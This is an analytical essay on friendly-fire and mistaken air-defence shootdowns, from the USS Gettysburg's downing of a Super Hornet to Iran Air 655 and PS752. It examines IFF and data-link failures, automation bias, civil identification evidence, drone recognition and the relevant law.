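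The strike group's legal adviser noticed "blue tracks", which mark friendly forces on the display, where the ships had reported a cruise missile. A voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." But the cruiser fired at the second jet within about a minute of the first launch. The jet's crew had just watched the first missile explode. The pilot switched on the afterburners and tried to outrun the incoming missile. The missile's motor burned out, and it passed one or two aircraft lengths (roughly 18 to 37 metres) behind the jet before falling into the sea.

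The Washington Times (2025) reports that this missile "deactivated before impact". The aircrew's account does not suggest that anyone aboard the cruiser aborted it, and the aircrew may have survived only because the missile ran out of energy. Gettysburg also targeted a third Super Hornet but did not fire, and the public accounts do not explain why.

The Navy's code word for suspected friendly fire is "Bittersweet". According to Marine Corps Times, the battle watch captain, the officer supervising the watch, gave no order to stop for almost five minutes after the first report of an engagement. TWZ reports that people called for a cease-fire but others ignored or did not hear the calls. Both accounts can be true if the calls came over a radio circuit and no formal order followed.

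An order could have prevented the second launch only if it came in the first minute. A slightly later order to "hold fire" might still have helped, because it tells American air-defence crews to stop missiles already in flight if they can, as well as to stop new launches. "Cease fire" only stops new launches. The third jet remained at risk for the rest of the five minutes.

The investigation concluded that the admiral commanding the strike group should have prevented the second shot, according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*. A minute is very little time for a senior officer on another ship to understand the situation and intervene. But the friendly symbols on a display and the voice on the radio were already evidence of a mistake. Whoever noticed that evidence needed a direct way to stop the cruiser without first persuading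 several people that a mistake had occurred.

### The faults in IFF and Link 16

IFF aboard Gettysburg had been failing intermittently for weeks. Several crew members described the symptoms to investigators, who listed "stale IFF video", missing Mode 5 video, IFF that did not correlate with the shared track picture, and "spiral tracks". "Video" here means the reply signals drawn on a display.

Stale video leaves an old reply on the screen after the aircraft has moved. A jet flying at 150 metres per second travels 1.5 kilometres in ten seconds, so a ten-second-old reply appears 1.5 kilometres behind it. The radar's newest echo then has no reply beside it, and the jet seems not to have replied even though its transponder did. The same fault can make an enemy that passes close to the old mark look friendly.

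When Mode 5 video is missing, the operator does not see the encrypted reply. Replies in the ordinary modes might still appear, but the public accounts do not record whether they did that night. Even an unencrypted reply would have been a reason to question whether the contact was a cruise missile.

The correlation fault arose where IFF connects to the Cooperative Engagement Capability (CEC), the Navy's network for combining radar tracks. If the software cannot match an IFF reply to the combined track, the track may give a friendly aircraft's position very accurately but not identify it as friendly. DOT&E had reported trouble with identification data on the same network in fiscal year 2012. The Navy had long known that this connection was weak, though the earlier report does not show that the same defect persisted for 12 years.

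The accounts do not define "spiral tracks". The term presumably means tracks that curl across the display instead of following an aircraft's real path. Such tracks would make it harder to tell which contact a reply belonged to.

Aircraft report their positions over Link 16 through precise participant location and identification (PPLI) messages, which should have provided a second way to recognise the jets. Investigators found that Link 16 had become "noticeably degraded" and had dropped out many times in the preceding days and hours. They also listed a separate problem with PPLI.

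The three-hour outage that evening ended more than two hours before the first shot. It could explain gaps in the crew's earlier knowledge of the mission, but it could not by itself explain the missing identities at 11:25 p.m. The PPLI problem, or another short loss of the link, is a more likely cause.

No public account mentions a fault in the Super Hornets' transponders. The recorded failures were on the ship and in its connections to other units, so the pilots could not have found them by checking their own switches.

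According to Business Insider, the Navy had identified "significant degradation" in the cruiser's main interoperability system early in the deployment, well before December. The degradation affected identification, shared tracking and the coordination of weapons. Commanders therefore had time to repair the system, restrict how the ship used it or at least warn every watch.

### What the watch believed

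The operators on duty did not know that IFF was malfunctioning. According to The Washington Times, the watch had changed while the jets were returning, and the new team saw unknown contacts despite "multiple data points" that should have identified them as friendly. Reports of the failures had not properly reached the chain of command, according to TWZ. Investigators also blamed an "expectation and false belief" that IFF and Link 16 were working.

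That belief greatly changes what a lack of identification implies. Suppose that, with working equipment, 6% of friendly aircraft give no usable IFF reply and 10% provide no position over Link 16. If the failures are independent, only 0.6% of friends lack both. If faults aboard the ship raise the two figures to 40% and 50%, 20% of friends lack both. Assuming enemies never provide either, Bayes' rule gives the following chances that a contact with neither is an enemy.

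| What the crew believes about its equipment | If 90% of contacts are friends | If 10% of contacts are friends |
|---|---|---|
| IFF and Link 16 work normally | 95% | 99.9% |
| Both have serious faults | 36% | 98% |

These figures are invented, but they separate two mistakes the crew made. If operators expect most contacts to be friendly, learning about the faults cuts the chance that a contact is hostile from 95% to 36%, a strong reason to check further. If they think nearly all friendly aircraft have landed, learning about the faults hardly changes that chance. The mistaken belief that the jets were back aboard could therefore have been as dangerous as the equipment failure.

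The crew could have checked both beliefs. The carrier should have had a list of its jets that had not landed, and asking for it might have shown that at least two friends were still airborne. The operators could have tested IFF on the cruiser's own helicopter, since they knew its position and identity. If its reply was missing or out of place, the fault was probably aboard the ship. But the IFF failures were intermittent, so a successful test before the watch change would not have guaranteed a correct display half an hour later.

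According to Breaking Defense, investigators thought people throughout the chain of command had relied too heavily on the accuracy of the ship's technology. This is automation bias, although the operators had no alarm to warn them that important information was missing. Fatigue may also have contributed. Task & Purpose quotes a finding that "physiological and psychological factors" may have made it harder for the watch to understand the situation.

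### Training and the captain's decision

Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with its strike group. Over the deployment, the cruiser and the carrier had been apart for nearly 60% of their time under way. One strike group official told investigators that a joint exercise before the deployment had lasted just two days, which left no time to try a different method when something did not work.

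Because of the separation, the cruiser's crew had less practice with the people and procedures that could have compensated for the faults. Its operators needed to know how the air wing returned to the carrier, whom to call about an unexpected contact, and which objections required an immediate halt. The investigation found that people across the strike group had enough information and time to prevent the incident but did not provide "forceful backup", the Navy's term for challenging a mistaken decision firmly enough to stop it.

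The finding on time is harder to judge because the public accounts do not include how long the crew tracked each jet before firing. The operators could have called the carrier if they saw the jets as unknown for several minutes, but they could have done much less if the full radar picture returned only seconds before the first launch. The finding is more persuasive for the strike group as a whole, because others in it had hours to notice that Link 16 was failing and weeks to deal with the IFF problems.

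Investigators still judged the captain's decision wrong "when measured against the totality of information available" to him, and called it "neither reasonable nor prudent". They also accepted that earlier decisions, some beyond his control, had constrained him, and that he had low situational awareness and his team could not help him regain it.

By the investigators' reasoning, a captain is responsible for what he understands when he fires, and also for knowing beforehand that his identification equipment is unreliable and his crew underprepared, and making allowances for both. That is a fair standard for Hodges, who had weeks of warning signs, but those who failed to pass the warnings on or sent the ship into combat with the problems unresolved are also responsible. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, who commanded US naval forces in Europe and Africa, accepted part of the blame, writing that he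 had failed to assess the total risk that had built up in the strike group.

Hodges left his post in January 2025. The Washington Times describes this as the end of a standard two-year tour and notes that the redacted investigation does not show whether the Navy removed him for cause. The Navy said it had taken "accountability actions" but did not publish them.

### The Aegis repairs

A Navy officer told reporters that the software fault on Gettysburg, which affected how IFF worked with other systems, was "not just a cruiser issue" and existed "across the board". More than 30 American surface warships had taken part in the fighting in the region. The officer did not say how many of them had the fault, or how often it hid a friendly reply.

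By December 2025, the Navy had spent over $55 million on correcting deficiencies in the Aegis combat system, according to a briefing that described the work as still in progress. The sum covers Aegis software problems in general, not just the IFF repair. It is slightly less than the price of the lost jet, which Business Insider puts at about $60 million.

The Navy also began 15 training initiatives and set up an Office of Warfighting Advantage to bring lessons from accidents into training. A senior official told reporters he could not say "with full confidence" that the service had addressed everything that might go wrong. According to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025), officials repeatedly called the accidents preventable despite the pressure of combat.

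Spending and training do not show whether the changes worked. A convincing test would put friendly aircraft with working transponders near an Aegis ship, cause the recorded display and data-link faults without warning the crew, and count how often the operators noticed. It would also need real or realistically simulated attackers, because a crew can avoid every friendly-fire incident by never shooting.

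### Three F-15Es over Kuwait

On 2 March 2026, in the opening days of the war between the United States and Iran, three US Air Force F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait. The first explanation was that Kuwaiti air defences had shot them down by mistake. By 4 March, unnamed sources had attributed the losses to a Kuwaiti F/A-18 fighter. But nine months later, Frank (2026), in *Pentagon Drops Term ‘Friendly Fire’ After US Fighter Jet Goes Down*, still wrote that Kuwaiti air defences had shot down the three jets.

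Whether a missile battery or a fighter fired matters because the two decide to fire in different ways. A battery may rely on software to classify a track and propose a shot, whereas a fighter pilot has a different radar and displays, may have instructions from a controller, and can sometimes look at the other aircraft. If a Kuwaiti pilot fired, the incident provides little evidence about automatic engagement by ground-based air defences.

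Neither explanation gives a reason for the mistake. These attributions omit several facts needed to find one: whether the shooter sent an IFF challenge, whether the F-15Es replied, whether the Kuwaiti equipment had the current keys, and whether any shared air picture showed the jets as friendly. The shooter's identity alone is not evidence of an IFF failure.

If investigators found that all three jets had appeared silent, that would suggest a shared cause. In the earlier invented example, about 6% of friendly aircraft gave no usable reply after two challenges. If such failures were independent, the chance of all three jets failing to reply would be 0.06³, or about one in 4,600. A wrong key or a faulty interrogator on the shooter's side could make all three appear silent, as could a mistake by the squadron that loaded the aircraft's codes.

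A pilot or crew that mistakes a formation for an enemy raid may attack several aircraft, so the number of aircraft lost does not show how many separate errors occurred. Three unrelated mistakes would suggest a much wider breakdown in Kuwait's air defence than a single one would.

### The F-16 near the Strait of Hormuz

On Friday 4 December 2026, a US Air Force F-16 pilot ejected near the Strait of Hormuz. An uncrewed American boat picked the pilot up, and Air Force helicopters completed the rescue off the coast of Oman. The pilot was in good condition.

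The first explanations for the F-16's loss conflicted. i24NEWS's *US F-16 likely shot down by Iranian missile near Hormuz* (2026) carried a report blaming Iran, and a semi-official Iranian news agency also credited Iranian air defences, but Iran's military blamed American fire. *Another American aircraft brought down US F-16 jet near Strait of Hormuz* (Pitas and Lang, 2026) reported that US Central Command gave its first public explanation on 6 December. Its preliminary assessment was that the pilot had ejected because of "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft", after Iran had launched drones and missiles at commercial ships and American forces.

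Other details come from unnamed sources. Gordon (2026), in *US Fighter Accidentally Shot Down F-16 Near Iran, Pentagon Says*, reports that the other aircraft is believed to be another F-16 and that both were defending ships and US forces. His magazine had reported friendly fire as the likely cause before Central Command confirmed it, which gives its sources some credibility, but Central Command has not confirmed the second aircraft's type. D'Urso (2026), in *“Incorrect Targeting” Brought Down the F-16 in the Strait of Hormuz*, cites a Fox News report that the lost jet was flying in a two-ship formation.

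Even how the jet was lost is uncertain. Officials did not tell Newsweek whether the second aircraft had fired a weapon. *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’* (Slayton, 2026) reports that it was unclear whether anything had hit the F-16 directly.

"Incorrect targeting" could describe several failures. A pilot might have mistaken the F-16 for an Iranian drone or missile, or might have chosen the right target only for the weapon to home on the friendly jet instead. IFF could help in the first case if the pilot challenged the contact and received a reply. In the second, correct identification might not have prevented the loss, so the remedy would lie in the weapon or in how the two jets kept clear of each other's fire.

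If the second aircraft was the other member of the formation, its pilot presumably knew a friendly aircraft was close by. Simple unawareness would then be less likely, but confusion about which contact was which would still be possible during an attack by drones and missiles. As of 6 December, Central Command said a full investigation was under way. It mentioned neither an IFF fault nor automated identification in its preliminary statement, so the loss is not yet evidence about either.

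### The Pentagon's new term

On the same day, the Pentagon's chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, announced that the department would stop using the term "friendly fire" and instead use "incorrect targeting" for "the engagement of U.S. or allied forces by friendly units". Parnell said there was nothing friendly about such incidents and that service members deserved the most accurate terminology.

The new term, "incorrect targeting", is less precise than "friendly fire", which specifies that forces attacked their own side. Outside the Pentagon's definition, it could also describe an attack on the wrong building or on a civilian aircraft. The new term also draws attention to the choice of target, although the error may have begun much earlier. Gettysburg's crew aimed at the tracks it meant to hit, after the ship's equipment and the watch had failed to recognise them as friendly.

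Frank writes that it is unclear whether the Pentagon changed the term to be more technically accurate or to present these accidents differently. The change will also make the accidents harder to count over time, because the Navy's Gettysburg investigation and decades of earlier records use the old term, and researchers will have to search for both.

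## Airliners and drones that carry no military IFF

Neither an airliner nor an enemy aircraft can answer an encrypted military challenge, so a missing reply does not help a crew tell one from the other. The crew needs other evidence, such as a civil transponder code, a flight plan, or information from an air traffic controller in contact with the pilot. Such evidence existed when a US cruiser shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and when an Iranian missile unit shot down a Ukrainian one in 2020. Small drones are harder to identify because many carry no transponder.

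### What civil evidence can add

Neither airliners nor enemy aircraft can answer an encrypted challenge, so silence has a likelihood ratio of 1 between them. If an area has ten airliners for every enemy aircraft, a contact that does not reply remains ten times as likely to be an airliner as an enemy aircraft. The missing reply only makes it less likely that the contact is a friendly military aircraft.

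A civil challenge is more informative. Airliners answer it with a four-digit Mode 3/A code that a controller has assigned, and usually with their altitude in Mode C. In an invented example, 99% of airliners reply with a plausible code, and 25% of enemies do the same to blend in. A plausible reply then raises the odds that the track is an airliner from 10 to 1 to about 40 to 1. If the track also matches a flight plan, as 80% of airliners and 10% of enemies do in this example, the odds rise to more than 300 to 1. That last figure is too high if an enemy who copies a civil code also copies a civil route.

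In the same example, a missing civil reply shifts the odds from 10 to 1 in favour of an airliner to about 7.5 to 1 against. Silence in the civil modes is therefore evidence against an airliner, unlike silence in the encrypted mode. An airliner with a broken transponder thus loses most of its protection.

| Evidence | What it adds | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Mode 3/A code | A controller can match it to a flight | Military aircraft can send such codes too |
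| Mode C altitude | Shows whether the aircraft is climbing or descending | The crew may misread it |
| Position broadcast (ADS-B) | Gives the aircraft's identity and position without a challenge | The defending unit may have no receiver |
| Flight plan or timetable | Gives the expected route and time | The flight may be late |
| Position in an airway | Fits normal civil traffic | Military aircraft may use the same airway |
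| Voice radio | The pilot can explain or turn away | The pilot may not hear the call or know whom it is for |
| Sighting by a fighter pilot | Shows the type and markings | There may be no fighter nearby |

Controllers can help most if they have a direct line to the air-defence unit. ICAO's *Policy Guidance for the Enhancement of Air Navigation Security*, which working groups from NATO and the European air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL prepared, treats following the approved flight plan as essential for identification. It also calls for civil and military centres to exchange radar data and to keep primary radar, which detects an aircraft from its echo even when its transponder has stopped. The guidance concerns hijacked and otherwise suspicious aircraft over Europe, where controllers usually have time to telephone. A missile crew may not, so it needs the civil information on its display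 before the track becomes urgent.

### Iran Air 655: a military code on the wrong track

On 3 July 1988, the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz. At 10:17 local time, Iran Air flight 655, an Airbus A300 bound for Dubai, took off from Bandar Abbas, a joint civil and military airfield. Seven minutes later, two missiles from the cruiser hit the airliner, killing all 290 people aboard.

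The main account is the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), which Rear Admiral William Fogarty led. His team had the ship's data tapes, which recorded radar measurements, received IFF signals and the operators' button presses. The tapes show that the airliner sent Mode 3 code 6760, climbed and stayed inside its airway from take-off until the missiles hit.

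An operator labelled the track "unknown-assumed enemy" as it left the Iranian coast, before anyone had reported a military code. The assumption of hostility therefore preceded the mistaken identification.

The cruiser's identification supervisor then selected the airliner's track and used a separate IFF panel to challenge it. The panel read replies only from a small area called the range gate. When an operator selected a track, the gate moved to the aircraft's position at that moment but did not follow it afterwards. The supervisor left the track selected for almost 90 seconds. At about 300 knots, the airliner covered some 7.5 nautical miles (14 kilometres) in that time, while the gate stayed over Bandar Abbas.

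During this period the panel showed a Mode 2 reply with code 1100, which American intelligence associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. Fogarty's team thought the reply probably came from a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas. A signal from there would not normally reach the ship, but that morning a layer of air near the sea was carrying radio waves beyond their usual range. The supervisor attributed the code to the airliner and reported a possible F-14.

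The Aegis computers did not make this error, because they accepted an IFF reply only if it matched a track, and they recorded only the civil code for this one. Another operator challenged the aircraft after the F-14 report and also received only a civil Mode 3 reply. The crew therefore had evidence within a few minutes that the military code did not belong to this aircraft. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, the officer coordinating air defence still accepted the link between the code and the aircraft because Iranian military aircraft were known to send both military and civil codes.

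### Timetables, warnings and a wrong altitude

The same officer had a sailor look for the flight in the published timetable, and the sailor reported that there was none. The Naval History and Heritage Command attributes the mistake partly to the dark control room, the time difference between Bandar Abbas and Dubai, and the flight's late departure. Iran Air 655 was due to leave at 9:50 and left 27 minutes late. A timetable is a poor way to identify aircraft if a 27-minute delay makes an airliner look unscheduled. An air traffic controller could have reported the actual departure, but American ships had too few suitable radios to monitor the international distress frequency and talk to civil controllers at the same time.

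The Americans sent nine radio warnings, five on a military distress frequency that airliners do not normally monitor and four on the international one. The investigators thought the pilot was probably not listening to the international frequency either, because the crew was busy with the climb and with two sets of controllers. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, called this failure to listen and respond "significantly negligent".

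Even a pilot who heard the calls might not have known who they were for. They addressed an "unidentified" or "unknown" aircraft, or later an "Iranian fighter", and gave its course, speed and altitude. Fogarty recommended a new form of warning that would include the aircraft's Mode 3 code. This was sensible because the pilot sets that code and can recognise it at once. The ship's crew had dismissed the airliner's Mode 3 signal, but they could have used its code to address the pilot.

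Obeying a warning could also be dangerous. On 8 June, a British Airways flight landing at Dubai turned on another American warship's instruction and nearly collided with a second airliner. Warships therefore needed to coordinate with air traffic controllers before directing airliners through crowded airspace.

Some people did suspect that the contact was an airliner. An officer aboard Vincennes saw it climbing slowly and called out "possible COMAIR", meaning commercial air. The captain, Will Rogers, raised a hand to acknowledge the call. On the frigate USS Sides, about 18 nautical miles away, crew members read a civil code and thought the contact was a regular passenger flight. They say they told an officer, but he did not remember being told. The captain of Sides judged that the aircraft was no threat to his ship and turned his attention elsewhere. He had an easier decision than Rogers because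 his ship was not fighting gunboats and the aircraft was not heading straight for it.

In the last minute, an operator aboard Vincennes reported that the aircraft was descending toward the ship. According to the data, it was climbing through about 12,000 feet. Medical officers who advised the inquiry suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a person unconsciously distorts evidence to fit what they expect. Fogarty also considered the simpler explanation that the operator had confused altitude with range, which was falling. The cruiser's large screens could not show altitude, and the senior air-defence officer did not check the figure on a smaller display in front of him.

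The crew's experience may have made a fighter seem more likely than it was. In the month before the shootdown, American ships in the area challenged 150 contacts, of which 125 were Iranian military aircraft and only two were airliners. Yet controllers in Oman handled at least 1,775 commercial flights in one week that July. The ships mostly challenged aircraft that already looked suspicious, so their record of challenges was a poor guide to overall air traffic. A better initial estimate for an aircraft leaving Bandar Abbas would have compared the ten commercial departures scheduled for that day with the number of military flights.

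### Did the wrong code matter?

In his endorsement of the inquiry, Crowe argued that even without the F-14 report, the contact would have remained an assumed enemy and the captain would have had to treat it the same way. He gave little weight to the civil code, because an attacker could send one as a disguise, or to the airway, because airways covered more than half the Gulf.

If a civil code, a civil route and a normal climb could all be deception, as Crowe argued, no signal from an airliner could prove that it was harmless, and an assumption of hostility would be hard to escape. The inquiry similarly concluded that only visual identification could positively distinguish a commercial aircraft from a hostile one, and no fighter was there to make that identification.

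But the captain did respond to evidence. According to General George Crist of US Central Command, he had planned to fire at 20 nautical miles but held back because the aircraft was not emitting radar signals that would support the F-14 identification. So he might have waited longer if nobody had told him that the aircraft was an F-14. Crist thought the false report of a descent "may have been pivotal", while Crowe doubted that it was decisive. Fogarty's team concluded that the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on his ship's computer data. These findings suggest that the errors probably mattered, even if the initial label made a shootdown possible without them.

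The inquiry recommended no punishment, but it did recommend making the range gate follow the selected track, finding a way to show altitude on the large screens, and adding drones that imitate airliners to live missile exercises. The drones would test whether a crew can hold fire as well as hit a target.

Early public statements repeated the crew's errors. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* compares Crowe's first account of a fast, diving aircraft outside the air corridor with Fogarty's finding that it was slower, climbing and inside the corridor. First accounts of more recent shootdowns therefore warrant caution, even those from senior officers.

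### Flight 752: a radar turned the wrong way

Early on 8 January 2020, Iran fired ballistic missiles at two bases in Iraq that housed American troops. It expected a counterattack, put its air defences on the highest alert and placed missile units around Tehran, but kept the capital's airspace open. At 06:12 local time, Ukraine International Airlines flight 752 took off from Imam Khomeini International Airport. A unit of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps fired two missiles at it, killing all 176 people aboard.

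Most of what is known comes from two official accounts. The Civil Aviation Organization of Iran's *PS752 Accident Investigation Factual Report* (2020) draws on the missile unit's records. The Government of Canada's *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* (2021) examines Iran's reports using public evidence and classified intelligence. The Canadian team had no access to the operator, the unit or the undisturbed crash site. Iran did, but it excluded the military's conduct from its civil investigation. The Canadian report is therefore more useful on what Iran left out, but the detailed sequence of events inside the missile unit comes mainly from Iranian evidence.

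According to the Iranian account, the unit moved about 100 metres at 04:54 and its crew failed to realign it with north. The system then displayed every direction with an error of 107 degrees, a figure Iran later corrected to 105. The airliner was approaching from the south-east, on a bearing of 143 degrees. Adding 107 gives 250, so the screen showed it approaching from the west-south-west, roughly the direction of Iraq. The Canadian team found the unit's technical characteristics consistent with such an error.

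The size of the error is easier to see as a distance. An aircraft at range r appears in a place that is

2 × r × sin(105° ÷ 2) = 1.59 × r

away from its true position. At a range of 20 kilometres, that is about 32 kilometres. Even if the operator had received a perfect list of airliners and their positions, this track would not have matched any of them.

The error rotated the whole picture but left each aircraft's range, speed, height and rate of climb unchanged, and an aircraft approaching the unit still appeared to approach. The operator could have compared the track's steady climb with the low, level flight normally expected of a cruise missile. But the head of the Guard Corps' aerospace force said that the air-defence network had warned units several times that night of incoming cruise missiles, so a target that appeared to come from the direction of Iraq fitted what the operator had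 been told.

### No answer from the coordination centre

The operator detected the aircraft at 06:13:56 and, by Iran's account, tried to report it to a coordination centre 23 seconds later, but the message did not get through. He fired after another 20 seconds without a reply. That was 43 seconds after detection, though an Iranian general said publicly that the operator had ten seconds to decide. The operator saw that the target was still flying and fired a second missile half a minute after the first.

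Iran said its rules did not authorise an operator to shoot in this situation, when he could not reach the centre and had received no order to fire. The Government of Canada found nothing to contradict that claim. It thought Iran had probably delegated firing authority to a lower level than usual, but considered it very unlikely that the operator could launch without approval. On that evidence, the rule was right for the situation and the operator did not follow it.

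The rule also depended on a working link at a time when Iran expected heavy traffic on its military network. The Canadian team found no evidence of jamming. It considered it plausible that the equipment or the people at the centre were overloaded, but could not confirm that the operator had tried to call. A physical or software lock that required an order from the centre would have enforced the rule, but it would also have stopped the unit from firing at a real cruise missile while the link was down. This may be why armed forces often prefer to rely on procedure.

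### Civil information that did not reach the missile unit

From about 04:00, Iran required each departing airliner to get military approval before starting its engines, so that the defence network would recognise it. Controllers requested approval for flight 752 at 05:52, and the flight received it by 05:55, 17 minutes before take-off. Receivers on the ground also picked up the aircraft's transponder and ADS-B broadcasts.

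Part of the Iranian military therefore knew that an airliner was about to leave, but the public reports do not show that the missile unit did. *Command and Control Failures*, a part of the Canadian report also published separately, notes that Iran never explained where the unit or its immediate headquarters fitted into the structure that shared civil flight data.

The Canadian team also argues that the unit's commanders missed several chances to find the alignment error. Nine flights left the airport before flight 752 that day, including four that left after 04:54 and followed similar paths. If the unit had tracked those four, each would have appeared in the wrong place. Iran says the system was on standby until 06:07, which would explain why nobody noticed, but the Canadian team thinks a unit on high alert would probably have been operating. That inference is reasonable, but it does not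 come from the unit's records. In either case, the crew could have found the error by comparing the position of one known airliner on its radar with the position civil controllers had for it.

Closing the airspace would have protected flight 752 without anyone having to identify it. Iran judged the risk of misidentifying departing flights to be low and did not warn airlines before the flight left. The Government of Canada puts much of the responsibility on those decisions and rejects Iran's emphasis on the operator. The evidence supports Canada's view, because the operator's mistakes could kill airline passengers only while airliners were flying past a missile unit on high alert.

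### The law on doubt and civil aircraft

The law of armed conflict forbids attacks on civilian objects, including airliners that are not being used for military purposes. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977) requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is not civilian. If they doubt whether an object normally used for civilian purposes is making an effective contribution to military action, Article 52 requires them to presume that it is not.

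These rules do not settle what a missile crew must do about a silent radar contact. The presumption in Article 52 covers an object that is normally civilian, such as a school or a house, but the crew does not know what kind of object it has detected. The Protocol also limits how far these articles apply to combat at sea or in the air that does not affect civilians on land, and separately requires "all reasonable precautions" to avoid civilian losses in such combat. Neither the United States nor Iran has ratified the Protocol, so its rules bind them only where they have become customary law.

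States have disagreed about how much doubt should stop an attack. When Britain ratified the Protocol, it declared that the similar presumption for people applies only where substantial doubt remains, and does not override a commander's duty to protect troops. The Pentagon's Law of War Manual once denied that customary law contained such a presumption. Its 2023 revision requires commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives. Under that wording, a missing encrypted reply should not be enough to justify an attack, because airliners never send one. Speed, course and ignored warnings can still count as evidence, and Rogers believed he had evidence of all three kinds.

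Outside armed conflict, the main rule is Article 3 bis of the Chicago Convention, the treaty that governs international civil aviation. States adopted it in 1984, after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, and it came into force in 1998. It requires states to refrain from using weapons against civil aircraft in flight, and to avoid endangering the people aboard if they intercept one. It makes no exception for mistakes, but it sets no standard for how certain an air defence crew must be that an aircraft is not civil before firing.

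The article leaves states' rights under the United Nations Charter intact, including self-defence, and much of the disagreement is about those rights. *Defending Territorial Integrity in case of Aerial Incursions* (Boeynaems, 2025), a set of slides giving a Belgian military lawyer's personal views, describes several competing positions on aircraft that enter a state's airspace without permission. On one view, every incursion is an armed attack and justifies force in self-defence. On another, only the gravest uses of force count as armed attacks. An unarmed surveillance aircraft would be a lawful target under the first view but not the second. Other lawyers set a lower threshold for aircraft because they are fast and can do great damage, or argue that customary law permits force against intruders even without an armed attack.

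For civil aircraft, Boeynaems favours an approach closer to policing, starting with an order to land. For incursions generally, the slides require positive identification before force, with warnings first unless the intruder has already fired or the matter is urgent. Urgency was the justification in both airliner cases, so that exception can remove the protection when crews are most likely to be wrong.

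National law also differs on airliners that hijackers have turned into weapons. In 2006, Germany's Constitutional Court overturned a law that let the armed forces shoot down such aircraft. A Russian counter-terrorism law passed the same year permits it. Iran sued the United States at the International Court of Justice in 1989 over Iran Air 655, but the two governments settled in 1996, so no international court ruled on the case. The United States paid compensation to the victims' families without accepting legal liability.

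### Drones without a transponder

A large military drone can carry the same encrypted transponder as a fighter, but a small quadcopter often cannot, because the equipment would be too heavy, use too much power or cost more than the drone. Commanders may also not want to put secret keys in a machine that is likely to crash in enemy territory. If friendly and hostile small drones both lack transponders, the likelihood ratio for a missing reply is again 1.

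In late February 2024, shortly after arriving in the Red Sea, the German frigate Hessen fired at an unidentified drone. The German defence ministry confirmed that the drone was not hostile and that the ship had first asked allies in the area whether it was theirs. Press reports identified it as an American MQ-9 Reaper, a large drone with a wingspan of about 20 metres, and said that both of the frigate's missiles missed because of a technical fault. The allies' negative answers made the drone seem more suspicious than it was. They showed only that those allies did not know of the drone, and a coalition's shared air picture may not include a national mission.

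On 28 January 2024, a drone launched by an Iran-backed militia struck the living quarters at Tower 22, an American outpost in Jordan, and killed three American soldiers. American officials initially suggested that the defenders had made the opposite error and mistaken it for a friendly drone that was returning at about the same time. By early February, press accounts of the military's preliminary findings pointed instead to a drone that had flown too low for the outpost's sensors to detect. If so, the defenders never had a track to misidentify, and the attack is a poor argument for treating every returning drone as hostile.

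### Recognising a friendly drone

Without a transponder reply, defenders have to rely mostly on knowing where their own drones are. They can use procedural identification, as for crewed aircraft, or a shared record of drone flights such as the one in Ukraine's Delta software. Both methods require the air-defence unit to have the information before the drone arrives.

A return procedure has to prevent the kind of mistake described in the early account of Tower 22. Suppose a base expects 20 friendly drones a day and presumes that any drone is friendly during a ten-minute window around each return. If the windows do not overlap, they cover 200 minutes, or 14% of the day, so an attacker who arrives at random has a 14% chance of being presumed friendly. Cutting each window to two minutes reduces this to 2.8%. Also requiring drones to return through a 30-degree sector, one-twelfth of the compass,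 reduces it to about 0.2%. An enemy who has watched the returns can do much better than chance, so the base would need to vary its times and sectors.

Tighter rules also put more friendly drones at risk. A drone that meets a headwind may miss a two-minute window, and one that loses satellite navigation may return from the wrong direction. If the control link still works, the operator can tell the defenders about the delay. A drone that has lost both navigation and its link will look like an intruder, like the fighter with electrical damage in the earlier example.

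A camera can show a drone's shape, and a receiver can detect its control signal, but both sides may fly the same commercial model on similar frequencies. A drone on a pre-programmed route may send no signal. A coded radio beacon lighter and cheaper than a full transponder could help if every unit that might shoot has a receiver for it. Otherwise the beacon has the same weakness as flight 752's civil broadcast, which was correct but useless to an operator who did not have it.

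Boeynaems observes that states are readier to use force against drones than against crewed aircraft, but argues that the same law should apply to both. Drones are also harder to warn, because no pilot is aboard to see a fighter's signals or answer the radio. The greater readiness to shoot is understandable when a mistake destroys only a machine, but it is dangerous when a crewed aircraft is mistaken for something uncrewed. The operator who fired at flight 752 thought the airliner was a cruise missile.

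Friendly-fire losses of drones are hard to measure. A crew that shoots down a cheap drone may never learn whose it was, and an operator who loses the video feed often cannot tell friendly jamming from enemy jamming or a mechanical fault. Total loss figures are therefore a poor measure of identification failures unless someone has matched each loss with records of flights, gunfire and jamming in the same area. Units that already record their drone flights could make that comparison to find out whether a new beacon or return procedure saves friendly drones, and whether it lets more hostile ones through.

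## When assuming hostility is justified, and what can replace it

Treating a contact that doesn't reply to an identification signal as an enemy makes sense when attackers are common, missing one would do far more harm than shooting down a friendly aircraft, and the crew has no time to learn more. When any of these conditions isn't met, other measures can protect friendly aircraft while still letting the defender fire on attackers, though each has drawbacks.

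### The military case for the assumption

A crew with 45 seconds to decide can check three contacts with a neighbouring unit if each call takes 15 seconds. If twelve silent contacts arrive together, the crew will reach the last safe moment to fire with nine still unchecked. It then needs a default for those nine, and holding fire lets through every attacker among them.

Assuming hostility also removes an advantage that an enemy could gain by learning the defenders' habits. If crews always wait for a second sign of hostility, an attacker benefits from giving none, for instance by following a returning strike formation and turning toward the target at the last moment.

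The losses may also be very unequal, because a missile that gets through can kill dozens of people aboard a ship, while a fighter carries one or two. The Office of Technology Assessment warned that very strict rules of engagement could lead to more deaths from enemy fire than they prevent from friendly fire. It drew total losses as a curve that first falls and then rises as the rules become stricter. The curve is a sketch, with no figures to show where losses are lowest.

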